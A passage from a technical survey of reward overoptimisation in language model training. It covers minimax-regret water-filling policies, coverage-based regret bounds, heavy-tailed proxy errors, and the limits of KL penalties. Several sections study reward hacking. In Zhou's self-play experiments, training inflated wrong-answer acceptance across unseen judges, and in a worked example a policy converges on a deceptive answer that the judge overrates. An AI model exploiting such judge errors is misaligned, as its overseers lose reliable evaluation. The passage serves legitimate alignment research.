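With δ = 0.5, the calculated worst-case regret is zero, but the true reward lies outside the set and the actual regret is 1. With δ = 100, the guarantee holds, but it only limits regret to 50, and the judge's scores have so little effect that the policy is almost a coin toss.

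Wang and colleagues set their starting budget with a pilot sample. They generate responses from the initial model, score them with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and use the ℓ1 difference between the two sets of scores. This takes little work, but it measures errors only on responses that the initial model tends to give, and the judge in the two-answer example looked accurate on such responses. The stronger reward model may also have errors.

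Dandapanthula and colleagues report that a good choice for M is roughly the root-mean-square gap between the judge and the true reward under the model optimised against the judge. In the two-answer example this gap is 1.58, compared with 0.35 under the reference model. Measuring the gap under the optimised model requires training that model against the uncorrected judge and then labelling some of its outputs.

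Their cap S depends less on evidence about the judge. To keep sampling practical, they choose S so that their sampling method accepts a target share of outputs, 80% in their main clinical experiment. Both scores in that experiment ranged from 0 to 1, so the largest and smallest errors could differ by at most 2, but the permitted values of S ran from 2 to 256. S should therefore not be read as an estimate of how wrong the judge is.

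A budget can also grow during training, as the model moves away from the responses on which the proxy was accurate. Wang and colleagues use

δ(π) = δ₀ + a · KL(π‖π₀)

where δ₀ comes from the pilot sample and a is a constant that they tune using the stronger reward model. The KL divergence here enlarges the uncertainty set and does not act as a penalty on the policy.

The reason for this choice is an inequality. Write h(y) = |r̂(y) − r*(y)| for the size of the proxy's error. For any λ > 0,

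E_π[h(y)] ≤ (1/λ) [KL(π‖π₀) + log E_π₀ exp(λh(y))]

This follows from the exponential-tilt result in the first section. If h were the reward and λ the pressure, no policy could achieve a KL-regularised objective above (1/λ) log E_π₀ exp(λh(y)). Moving the KL term to the other side gives the inequality. The last term depends only on the reference model, so the bound on the average error rises linearly with the KL divergence.

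In the two-answer example with λ = 1, the limit is 0.18 for the reference model and 1.73 for the judge-optimised model. The actual average errors are 0.06 and 1.26.

The inequality supports the shape of the budget more than its size. Calculating the last term requires knowing the proxy's errors, and because those errors appear in an exponent, a few rare ones can dominate it. In the example with the deceptive answer, an error of 10 that occurs once in a thousand responses raises the term from 0 to 3.1 at λ = 1. The inequality also limits the average error under the current policy, whereas an ℓ1 budget limits the total error over all responses. Wang and colleagues treat the first limit as an analogue of the second.

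### Errors shared by many responses or judges

Proxy errors often follow a pattern. For example, a judge that rewards confident writing may overrate a million responses by 2 points each. If its other scores are correct, the true reward is 2 million away from the judge in ℓ1 distance but only 2 away in sup-norm distance. An ℓ1 budget based on a few isolated errors would exclude the true reward from the plausible set.

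One way to build the set is to use several judges and treat each one's scores as a plausible reward. Accepting an answer only if every judge accepts it then applies the worst-case value rule to this set. This works if every mistake is noticed by at least one judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether this condition still holds after a model has trained against a judge.

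Zhou used self-play, in which one model both writes and judges the answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones, and the process ran twice. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the accuracy of the model's final answers. The answer format discouraged long reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many mistakes for training to exploit.

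On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated, so the judge's reward caused the inflation. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only 9 points when the model reasoned at length and started with 84% accuracy.

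Other judges, which had played no part in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge in the study by Zhou | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. On average across the runs, the three judges together accepted 65% of wrong answers after self-play. Requiring all three to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. In the run shown, they unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, where independent mistakes would have produced about 497. For each of these answers, the true reward was lower than every judge's score, so it fell outside the set.

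Zhou explains this with a model in which all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose each of three judges has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. If their decisions are otherwise independent, all three accept it 22% of the time. If training makes the answer more plausible and raises each chance to 95%, all three accept it 86% of the time. Adding judges would lower that figure, but further training can raise it again. Zhou proves that the same problem affects any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection.

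Training directly against the three judges raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge that had no role in training went from accepting 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. In a separate set of runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and training rewarded only answers that matched its own. It accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

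The procedure depends on a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it reduced score inflation for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The procedure also needs a final answer that the judge can check for a match, which an essay or a clinical note does not have. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or tests in advance, but leaves this to future research.

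## The regret-minimising distribution over a list of responses

Once a developer has chosen an uncertainty set, they must find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Wang and colleagues solve this problem exactly for an ℓ1 ball around the proxy, where δ limits the total error over all responses to a prompt. Their solution is a short formula that converts the responses' proxy scores into probabilities.

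### One prompt at a time

The formula handles a single prompt, which is enough for a fully flexible policy, meaning one that can set its probabilities for each prompt without affecting any other. Its overall regret is the average of its regrets on the individual prompts. The worst reward function for one prompt doesn't restrict the worst one for another, so minimising regret on each prompt separately also minimises the average.

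This argument needs a separate budget for each prompt. If one budget covered all prompts, the adversary (the imagined opponent who picks the least favourable reward) could use it all on the prompts where the policy was most vulnerable, and the prompts would no longer be independent.

A real network is less flexible because it uses the same weights for every prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too often, gives an approximate formula for how one training step on a prompt x changes the answers to another prompt x′. The change is a product of three factors, one of which measures how much the outputs for x and x′ depend on the same weights. The prompts would train independently only if that factor were zero for every pair of different prompts.

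Suppose a network cannot tell two prompts apart. A refusal is worth 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and a helpful answer is worth the reverse. A policy that could distinguish the prompts would earn 1 on both, but this network earns 0.5 on average however often it refuses. Wang and colleagues treat the solution for each prompt separately as the target, which training approximates as well as the network allows.

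### How the adversary spends its budget

A fixed policy gives response i with probability πᵢ. The adversary chooses a reward function in the ball and compares the policy with the best alternative under that reward. The best alternative can always be a single response, because no mixture has a higher expected reward than the best response in it.

Suppose the adversary picks response i as the alternative and raises its reward by δ. The alternative gains δ, while the policy gains only δπᵢ because it gives that response only some of the time. The regret therefore grows by δ(1 − πᵢ). Lowering the reward of another response j by δ would increase the regret by δπⱼ, which is never more, because πᵢ and πⱼ add up to at most 1. Splitting the budget between several responses only averages these effects. The adversary therefore loses nothing by spending the whole budget on i, and the largest regret is

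δ + maxᵢ(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − E_π[r̂]

The middle term identifies the adversary's target, the response with the largest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ. This response has a high proxy reward but a low probability under the policy.

Consider three responses with proxy scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and let δ = 0.5. If the policy always gives the first response, the values of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The second value is the largest, so the adversary raises the second response's reward from 0.8 to 1.3, which causes a regret of 0.3. Giving the second response some of the time reduces this regret but increases the regret when the adversary raises the first response's reward instead. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first two values both equal 0.65, and raising either response's reward causes a regret of 0.21. No other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

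| Policy, with δ = 0.5 | Probabilities | Largest regret | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the top response | (1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Maximise worst-case value | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.35 | 0.65 |

When the objective is worst-case value, the adversary instead lowers the reward of the policy's most common response, so the optimal policy maximises E_π[r̂] − δ maxᵢ πᵢ. This penalises concentration on any response, regardless of its score. In the example, the resulting policy has a larger worst-case regret than always giving the top response.

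### Water-filling

The general solution caps r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ at a level t for every response. Every response that scores above t then needs a probability of at least (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ. The policy gives each of these responses its minimum and assigns any leftover probability to the response with the highest proxy score.

Lowering the level t by a small amount ε reduces the largest regret by ε, but each response above the level then needs ε/δ more probability. This probability comes from the top response, so the average proxy score falls by ε/δ times the sum of those responses' gaps from the top score. Lowering t is worthwhile as long as that sum is less than δ.

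With the responses in descending order of score, the best level t* is therefore the lowest t that satisfies two conditions:

- Σᵢ max(0, r̂ᵢ − t) ≤ δ, so that the minimum probabilities add up to no more than 1.
- Σ(r̂₁ − r̂ᵢ) ≤ δ, summing over responses that score above t, so that reaching this level was worth its cost.

The policy is then

πᵢ = max(0, r̂ᵢ − t*)/δ for i ≥ 2

π₁ = 1 − (π₂ + … + πₙ)

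Wang and colleagues call this a *water-filling* rule, after a method for dividing a transmitter's power among channels. That method resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. Here the budget corresponds to the water, and a larger budget adds lower-scoring responses to the mixture.

In the example with δ = 0.5, the first condition gives (1.0 − t) + (0.8 − t) = 0.5, so t* = 0.65. The second response has probability 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, and the third has probability zero because it scores below t*. With δ = 0.1, the policy always gives the top response, because no error of that size could close the 0.2 gap to the second. The second response has positive probability when δ exceeds 0.2, and the third when δ exceeds 1.2. With δ = 2, t* is 0.033 and the probabilities are about (0.48, 0.38, 0.13).

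When the first condition sets the level, the formula is the same as *sparsemax* applied to the scores divided by δ. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced this function to turn scores into probabilities, some of which can be exactly zero. An exponential tilt gives some probability to every response that the reference model might give. The sparsemax calculation takes little compute. A program sorts the scores, finds the number k of responses with scores above the level, and sets the level to (sum of the top k scores − δ)/k.

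The second condition matters when the top response is far ahead of many others. Suppose the scores are (1, 0, 0, 0) and δ = 2. The first condition alone would give probabilities of (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125) and a worst-case regret of 1.125. But the gaps between the top score and the other three add up to 3, which is more than δ, so always giving the top response is better, with a worst-case regret of 1.

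With two responses, water-filling matches the rule that statisticians use to choose between two treatments. Jin and colleagues find that minimax regret picks one treatment when the data show which is better, and randomises otherwise. In the earlier job-training example, where the effect could be anywhere from −1 to +3, the rule would train 75% of people, the same as the share of bad answers in the two-answer example at δ = 2.

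Norms strictly between ℓ1 and the sup-norm have no comparable formula. Wang and colleagues show that the problem is still convex, so numerical methods can solve it for a short list. But the adversary's gain from a response depends on how the policy divides its probability among all the other responses, which is hard to estimate from samples.

### When the proxy ranks responses correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that, for any given δ, the minimax-regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy if the proxy ranks every response correctly, even if it gets the distances between responses wrong.

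The proof compares how much probability the two policies give to the highest-ranked responses. Under an ℓ1 budget, the policy that maximises worst-case value gives equal probability to the top m responses, for some m. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) derives the same form of solution for a related problem. The minimax-regret policy divides its probability among the top k responses and never gives a lower-ranked response more than a higher-ranked one.

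The remaining step is to show that k is no larger than m. Minimax regret includes the j-th response only if δ exceeds the sum of that response's gaps from all those above it. Under the same condition, adding the j-th response to an equal mixture of the first j − 1 increases the worst-case value, so the worst-case-value policy includes every response that the minimax-regret policy does. The minimax-regret policy therefore gives at least as much probability as the worst-case-value policy to the best response, to the best two together, and so on down the list. Since the true rewards fall in the same order, its average true reward is at least as high.

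If the true rewards in the three-response example are 10, 4 and 0, minimax regret gives an expected reward of 8.2 at δ = 0.5 and worst-case value gives 7. Always choosing the top response gives 10, and no policy can do better under the theorem's assumption. The theorem therefore shows which rule loses less reward by hedging when hedging is unnecessary.

The theorem does not cover a judge that ranks a bad response first, which is what makes overoptimisation harmful. Suppose the first response is really worth −1 and the judge is right about the other two. The total error is 2, so the true reward is just inside the ball with δ = 2.

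| Policy, with δ = 2 | Probabilities | Actual reward | Largest regret over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the top response | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.80 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | (0.48, 0.38, 0.13) | −0.14 | 1.20 |
| Maximise worst-case value | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.03 | 1.63 |

The worst-case-value rule does better here because it does not use the judge's ranking, which is misleading in this example. Minimax regret has a regret of 0.94, below its guaranteed maximum of 1.20, but that guarantee is for the worst reward in the ball, so another rule can still do better under this particular reward. Water-filling never gives a response more probability than one with a higher proxy score. If the judge scores a bad answer above a good one, the policy therefore cannot make the good answer more likely than the bad one, although it can reduce how often it gives the bad one.

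### Large budgets and the role of the reference model

When the budget is large enough for the policy to include every response, the formula becomes

πᵢ = 1/n + (r̂ᵢ − r̄)/δ

where n is the number of responses and r̄ is their average proxy score. As δ grows, the second term vanishes and the policy approaches the uniform distribution. Wang and colleagues state that this formula applies once δ exceeds the sum of all the responses' leads over the lowest-scoring one. The second condition above must also hold, so δ must be at least the sum of their gaps from the top. Even the top response then has a probability of at most 2/n.

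A uniform choice among three reasonable answers is a sensible response to total ignorance, but a uniform choice among all possible texts would be useless because almost all of them are nonsense. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) put a typical vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens. Even if 1,000 of these made sense at every position, fewer than one in 10⁴³ random sequences of 20 tokens would make sense throughout.

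Adding a million meaningless strings to the three-response example, each with a proxy score of 0, shows what happens before that limit:

| Budget δ | Top response | Second | Third | All meaningless strings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 48% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99.89% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 2.5 million | 0.00014% | 0.00013% | 0.00011% | 99.9996% |

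Wang and colleagues describe the policy as moving continuously from the top response to complete hedging as the budget grows. In this example, it first spreads out, then returns to the top response, and finally jumps to an almost uniform distribution when δ passes about one million. At δ = 10, a probability of 8% is enough to reduce the second response's r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ to 0, the same as for the meaningless strings. Giving that response more probability would not help, because the adversary could raise the reward of one of those strings instead. Protecting them all reduces worst-case regret only when the budget exceeds the sum of their gaps from the top. The last row uses Wang and colleagues' default of 2.5 per response. Their training method does not produce this policy, because it applies the budget to small groups of sampled responses.

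*Entropy bonuses* reward a model for spreading its probabilities more evenly. They are meant to encourage exploration, not to reduce regret, but the uniform distribution maximises them, so experiments with them show how a pull towards that distribution affects text. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues that this pull brings little benefit and a large bias in language models because good tokens are sparse. When Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a strong bonus, its distribution over first tokens was nearly uniform by step 40, and most of its output was meaningless. A bonus one-fifth as large did not cause this collapse.

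Even a small chance of an invalid token also adds up over a long response. Huang and colleagues explain that if each token has a probability ε of being invalid, a response of T tokens remains coherent with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.001, that is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mild bonuses improved maths accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced it when the limit was 4,096 or more. On a number puzzle, the strongest bonus cut accuracy from 64% to about zero.

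Both groups responded by encouraging variety only among the model's most likely tokens. Huang and colleagues used either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set of tokens that held 99% of the probability. Jiang and colleagues combined a similar limit with two other changes, and their method averaged 54.6% majority-vote accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 49.2% for the ordinary bonus.

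The reference model can play the same role for complete responses. One option is to draw N responses from it and apply water-filling only to those. With a large budget, the policy then chooses at random among the N draws, which is equivalent to sampling once from the reference model. The policy therefore falls back on ordinary text, although its hedge still depends on which responses were drawn.

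Another option is to build the reference model into the formula. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies the policy

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/η)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximises the average proxy score minus η times the χ² divergence from π₀, a measure of distance based on the squared difference between the probability ratio π/π₀ and 1. If π₀ is uniform and η = δ/n, the formula is the same as water-filling when the first condition sets the level. Water-filling therefore treats every string as equally plausible before looking at its score. With a real reference model in the formula, a large η leads back to π₀. If π₀ gives meaningless strings one time in a million, so does the policy in that limit.

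Weighting the proxy's errors by how often the reference model gives each response would not help if the objective were still plain regret. Suppose three responses have equal proxy scores and reference probabilities of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%, and the average error under the reference model is at most 0.1. The adversary can then change the reward of the rarest response by up to 100, but that of the most common by at most 0.2. The minimax-regret policy gives the rarest response half the time, because always giving it and never giving it could each lead to a regret of 100.

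The reference model therefore needs to limit which alternatives the policy is compared with, as it does in KL-regularised regret, and also how wrong the proxy can be.

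## Regret bounds and the coverage they depend on

Both of these limits depend on *coverage*, which compares how often a policy gives each response with how often the reference model gives it. Good coverage limits how wrong the proxy can be about a policy, so an algorithm can guarantee lower regret.

### How far the proxy can misjudge a policy

Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference model:

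ε² = E_π₀[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²]

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the average ratio π/π₀ over the responses that π gives:

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y)

The reference model has C = 1, and every other policy has a larger C, which means worse coverage. A policy that always gives the same response y has C = 1/π₀(y), so C = 25 if the reference model gives that response 4% of the time. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as probable as it is under the reference model, so its C is at most N.

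Write V(π) for a policy's average true reward and V̂(π) for its average proxy score. Multiplying and dividing each term by √π₀(y) gives

V̂(π) − V(π) = Σ [√π₀(y) · (r̂(y) − r*(y))] · [π(y)/√π₀(y)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the root of the summed squares of the first factors times the same quantity for the second factors. Here those two quantities are ε and √C(π), so

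|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε√C(π)

This limit is exact when a policy concentrates on the proxy's errors. Suppose a judge scores every output correctly except one in 10,000, which it scores 1 too high. Its root-mean-square error ε is 0.01. A policy that always gives the overrated output has C = 10,000, so the limit ε√C is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is exactly how much the judge overrates this policy.

Coverage worsens quickly as training changes a model. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so C(π) is at least exp(KL(π‖π₀)). In training runs by Wang and colleagues, models scored best on a held-out reward model at KL divergences of 27 to 45. At a divergence of 27, C is at least 5 × 10¹¹, and with ε = 0.1 the bound allows the proxy to be wrong by more than 70,000. The bound is therefore useful for policies that favour fairly common responses, but it cannot predict how a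 heavily trained model will perform.

### Regret with and without a coverage penalty

Let π* be the best policy under the true reward. Maximising the proxy selects a policy π̂ with V̂(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*), so its regret satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)] ≤ ε√C(π*) + ε√C(π̂)

The proxy reward may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen policy π̂. C(π̂) has no upper bound, because maximising the proxy does not penalise responses that the reference model rarely gives.

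The alternative is to subtract the largest possible error before choosing, by maximising V̂(π) − ε√C(π). This quantity is never above the true value V(π), so

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε√C(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − ε√C(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2ε√C(π*)

The regret is now at most 2ε√C(π*), which does not depend on the coverage of the chosen policy. The same argument works for any other policy in place of π*. For the reference model, C = 1, so the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the reference model.

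The penalised value V̂(π) − ε√C(π) is also the policy's worst-case value over all rewards within root-mean-square distance ε of the proxy. The penalised rule is therefore the worst-case value rule applied to the squared-error set from the section on plausible rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach *pessimism*.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast in terms of data. A method that simply maximises a learned reward needs data that cover every policy it might choose, whereas a pessimistic method needs data that cover only the policy it has to compete with. The paper concludes that overoptimisation happens because existing algorithms use the data badly, not because the data lack the necessary information. The term ε√C(π̂) in the bounds above is the avoidable part.

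The earlier example with a deceptive answer shows how much this can matter. The reference model gives a dull answer worth 0 and a good answer worth 1 almost equally often, and the judge scores both correctly. One answer in 1,000 is deceptive, worth −5 but scored +5, so ε is 0.32.

| Policy | Deceptive answers | C | ε√C | Average judge score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
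| KL-regularised training, β = 4 | over 99.99% | 1,000 | 10 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| KL-regularised training, β = 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Maximise score minus ε√C | 2.1% | 2.4 | 0.49 | 1.09 | 0.87 |

KL-regularised training does best here at a pressure of about 0.5, but even then it achieves much less than the coverage penalty. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of the good answer over the dull one by exp(β), and those of the deceptive answer by exp(5β). Any pressure strong enough to remove the dull answers therefore makes the deceptive one common. Under the coverage penalty, the ratio π/π₀ rises only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, as in the χ² policy from the previous section. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes that KL-regularised training can fail to match the pessimistic guarantee whatever β the developer chooses.

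The penalised policy still gives the deceptive answer 21 times as often as the reference model. Its regret is 0.13, well within the guaranteed bound of 0.90. This result also depends on knowing ε, and an estimate from a sample of 100 ordinary answers would probably be zero.

An error shared by every response to a prompt does not affect their ranking. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts each prompt's average error under the reference model before measuring ε, and derives regret bounds from the remaining error. If σ is the standard deviation of the error on a prompt, the proxy can misstate a policy's improvement over the reference model by at most σ√(C(π) − 1). This bound is zero for the reference model, so maximising the proxy score minus the bound gives a policy at least as good as the reference model, provided that σ is correct.

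Lee and colleagues also compare two ways to train a reward model on numerical ratings. One fits the ratings directly, and the other fits the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Taking differences cancels any shift shared by all ratings for a prompt. They construct a case in which fitting the ratings directly leaves a constant regret, while fitting differences makes the regret shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of ratings. For linear reward models, neither method is always better, because taking differences can increase the noise in the estimates.

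### A limit that applies to every algorithm

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove the dependence on C(π*). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves this for any prompt, any reference model and any algorithm, however much computation it uses. Choose a number C* that is at least 16 and no larger than the greatest coverage coefficient any policy can have. There is then a true reward, a proxy with root-mean-square error at most ε and a comparison policy with C at most C*, for which the algorithm's regret is at least

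¼√(C*ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and C* = 25, this lower limit is 0.125. The penalised rule guarantees a regret of at most 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.0. The two bounds differ by a factor of eight but scale with ε and C in the same way. A later section describes a sampling method that achieves the same scaling.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the reference model includes a table in 4% of its responses, and the proxy scores every response 0.5. Responses without tables have a true reward of 0.5, but those with tables either all have a true reward of 1 or all have a true reward of 0. The proxy's root-mean-square error is 0.1 in both cases. The algorithm receives the same scores in both cases, so it must include tables in the same share q of its responses. If tables are good, the best policy always includes one, which gives C = 25, and the algorithm's regret is 0.5(1 − q). If tables are bad,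 its regret is 0.5q. For every q, at least one of these regrets is 0.25 or more.

The general proof also uses a proxy that scores all responses the same, and it has two cases, depending on how far the algorithm's policy departs from the reference model. If the algorithm's C is above C*/8, the proof constructs a true reward under which the reference model would have been much better. If C is C*/8 or less, it constructs a true reward that favours a policy further from the reference model. Requiring C* to be at least 16 ensures that the regret reaches the stated limit in the first case.

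These constructed rewards can be extreme. If ε is 0.1, the algorithm returns the reference model, and the rarest response has a one-in-a-trillion probability, the proof gives that response a true reward of about 100,000. The example with tables avoids this problem because all its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed when only ε and C are known. It does not imply that every proxy with error ε leads to this much regret. A proxy with the same ε could rank all the responses correctly, and maximising it would then cause no regret.

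### Absolute and relative coverage

The penalised rule maximises worst-case value. Wang and colleagues compare the guarantees for worst-case value and minimax regret using the earlier limit on mean absolute error, under a distribution μ that gives every response some probability, such as that of the reward model's training data:

E_μ|r(y) − r̂(y)| ≤ a

All the permitted error can fall on one response, whose reward can then be wrong by a/μ(y). The bounds therefore use the largest probability ratio where C uses the average:

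- The *absolute coverage* of π is A(π) = max_y π(y)/μ(y).
- The *relative coverage* of β and π is D(β, π) = max_y |β(y) − π(y)|/μ(y).

Wang and colleagues consider only policies within a fixed distance of the starting model, so π* is now the best of these permitted policies. If the true reward is in the set, maximising worst-case value gives a regret of at most 2a·A(π*). Minimising worst-case regret gives a regret of at most 2a times the largest D(β, π*), where β is any permitted policy that is best under some reward in the set.

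To prove the minimax-regret bound, it is enough to bound the regret of π* under every reward r in the set, because the minimax-regret policy's largest regret cannot exceed that of π*. No permitted policy β beats π* under the true reward r*. Both r and r* are within a of the proxy, so they are within 2a of each other. β can therefore beat π* under r by at most 2a·D(β, π*).

Either bound can be tighter. Suppose the training data contain response A 10% of the time and response B 90% of the time, and let a = 0.05.

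| Permitted policies | Best policy under the true reward | Absolute coverage | Largest relative coverage | Regret bound for worst-case value | Regret bound for minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those giving A 45% to 55% of the time | A 55% of the time | 5.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All | Always B | 1.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

When every permitted policy gives A about half the time, an error in A's reward affects all of them almost equally, so it has little effect on which one is best. This shared effect cancels out in relative coverage. Now suppose every policy is permitted and the proxy rates B above A by 0.3. If the set of plausible true rewards allows for the proxy underrating A by up to 0.5, always giving A could be the best policy, and the minimax-regret bound must account for that.

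The minimax-regret bound is tighter when all the plausible best policies are similar, which requires either a strict limit on how far the model may move or a small uncertainty set. Wang and colleagues use relative coverage to explain why the guarantees for worst-case value can be looser than those for minimax regret. But their inequalities allow the relative coverage of two policies to be as large as the sum of their absolute coverages.

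A looser bound does not mean that the rule performs worse. In the example, the bound is 1.00 when all policies are permitted, but the minimax-regret policy gives A 20% of the time and its regret is at most 0.16.

### Low error without low regret

A developer might hope to avoid these penalties by training a more accurate reward model. Lukas Fluri and colleagues examined when this works in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call a training distribution *safe* if optimising a policy against every reward model with an average error below a chosen limit gives regret below another chosen limit. They measure error relative to the range of the true reward and scale regret so that the worst policy has a regret of 1.

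Any distribution that gives every response a nonzero probability is safe if the average error is small enough. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and this requirement provably cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest response has a one-in-a-trillion probability, the average error must be smaller than about one trillionth of the reward's range.

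With the permitted error fixed at 1%, the distribution is unsafe if some bad policy's responses together make up less than 1% of the training data. A reward model can greatly overrate those responses while keeping its average error below 1%, and training will then favour them. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are rare in training data, so a reward model could score them highly and still appear accurate.

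Adding more data of this kind does not solve the problem if there are many such styles. Suppose 101 bad policies have no responses in common with one another. In any training distribution, at least one policy's responses make up less than 1% of the total, so every distribution is unsafe.

The result also holds for reward models trained on comparisons and for policies trained with a KL penalty, provided each prompt has a low-reward response that the reference model gives rarely enough. The deceptive answer illustrates this on a small scale. The judge's mean absolute error is only 0.01, but a policy trained with a KL penalty at β = 4 gives that answer almost every time.

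These results are consistent with the bound of 2ε√C(π*), which assumes a different way of choosing the policy. Fluri and colleagues consider policies that maximise the learned reward, either alone or minus a penalty with a fixed weight. The pessimistic rule sets its penalty according to the size of the error and the policy's coverage. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it ensures low regret only when the best policy has good coverage, whereas a safe distribution must ensure low regret in every case.

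The analysis also concerns the worst reward model that the permitted error allows, and does not estimate how often training would produce such a model. Fluri and colleagues describe their results as weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty can fail even when a policy stays very close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for proxy scores with a *heavy-tailed* distribution, where the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

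Their construction makes extremely high scores slightly more common. For example, suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, for every t above 1. The table shows the effect of increasing the probability of errors above t to 10/t:

| Threshold t | Original probability of a larger error | New probability | Increase in average error | KL divergence | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
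| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | about 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | about 10⁸ |

The average proxy score rises by about 15 in both rows while the KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward has light tails, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL divergence vanishes, so the large gain in proxy score reflects no gain in true reward. For a heavy-tailed proxy, the constant Z in the exponential tilt is infinite, so the KL-regularised objective has no maximum at any optimisation pressure.

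Coverage does reflect this change, since C rises from about 10⁵ to 10⁸. The proxy's root-mean-square error in this example is about 1.7, so the penalty ε√C is over 500 in the first row and about 17,000 in the second. Both penalties far outweigh a gain of 15. The positive bound still works for some heavy-tailed errors because it penalises poor coverage more strongly than KL divergence does, but it requires ε to be finite. If the error exceeded t with probability 1/t², its mean square would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

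Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. If a policy used the best of these in 1% of its responses, its average score would rise by only two or three hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of about 13. A wider search might find worse cases.

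Proxy scores with a limited range cannot be heavy-tailed, so a judge that gives marks from 0 to 9 cannot produce this particular failure. It can still overrate bad answers, as the deceptive-answer example shows. Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful condition, and they suggest that the overoptimisation seen by Gao and colleagues may arise because responses with large errors also tend to be bad.

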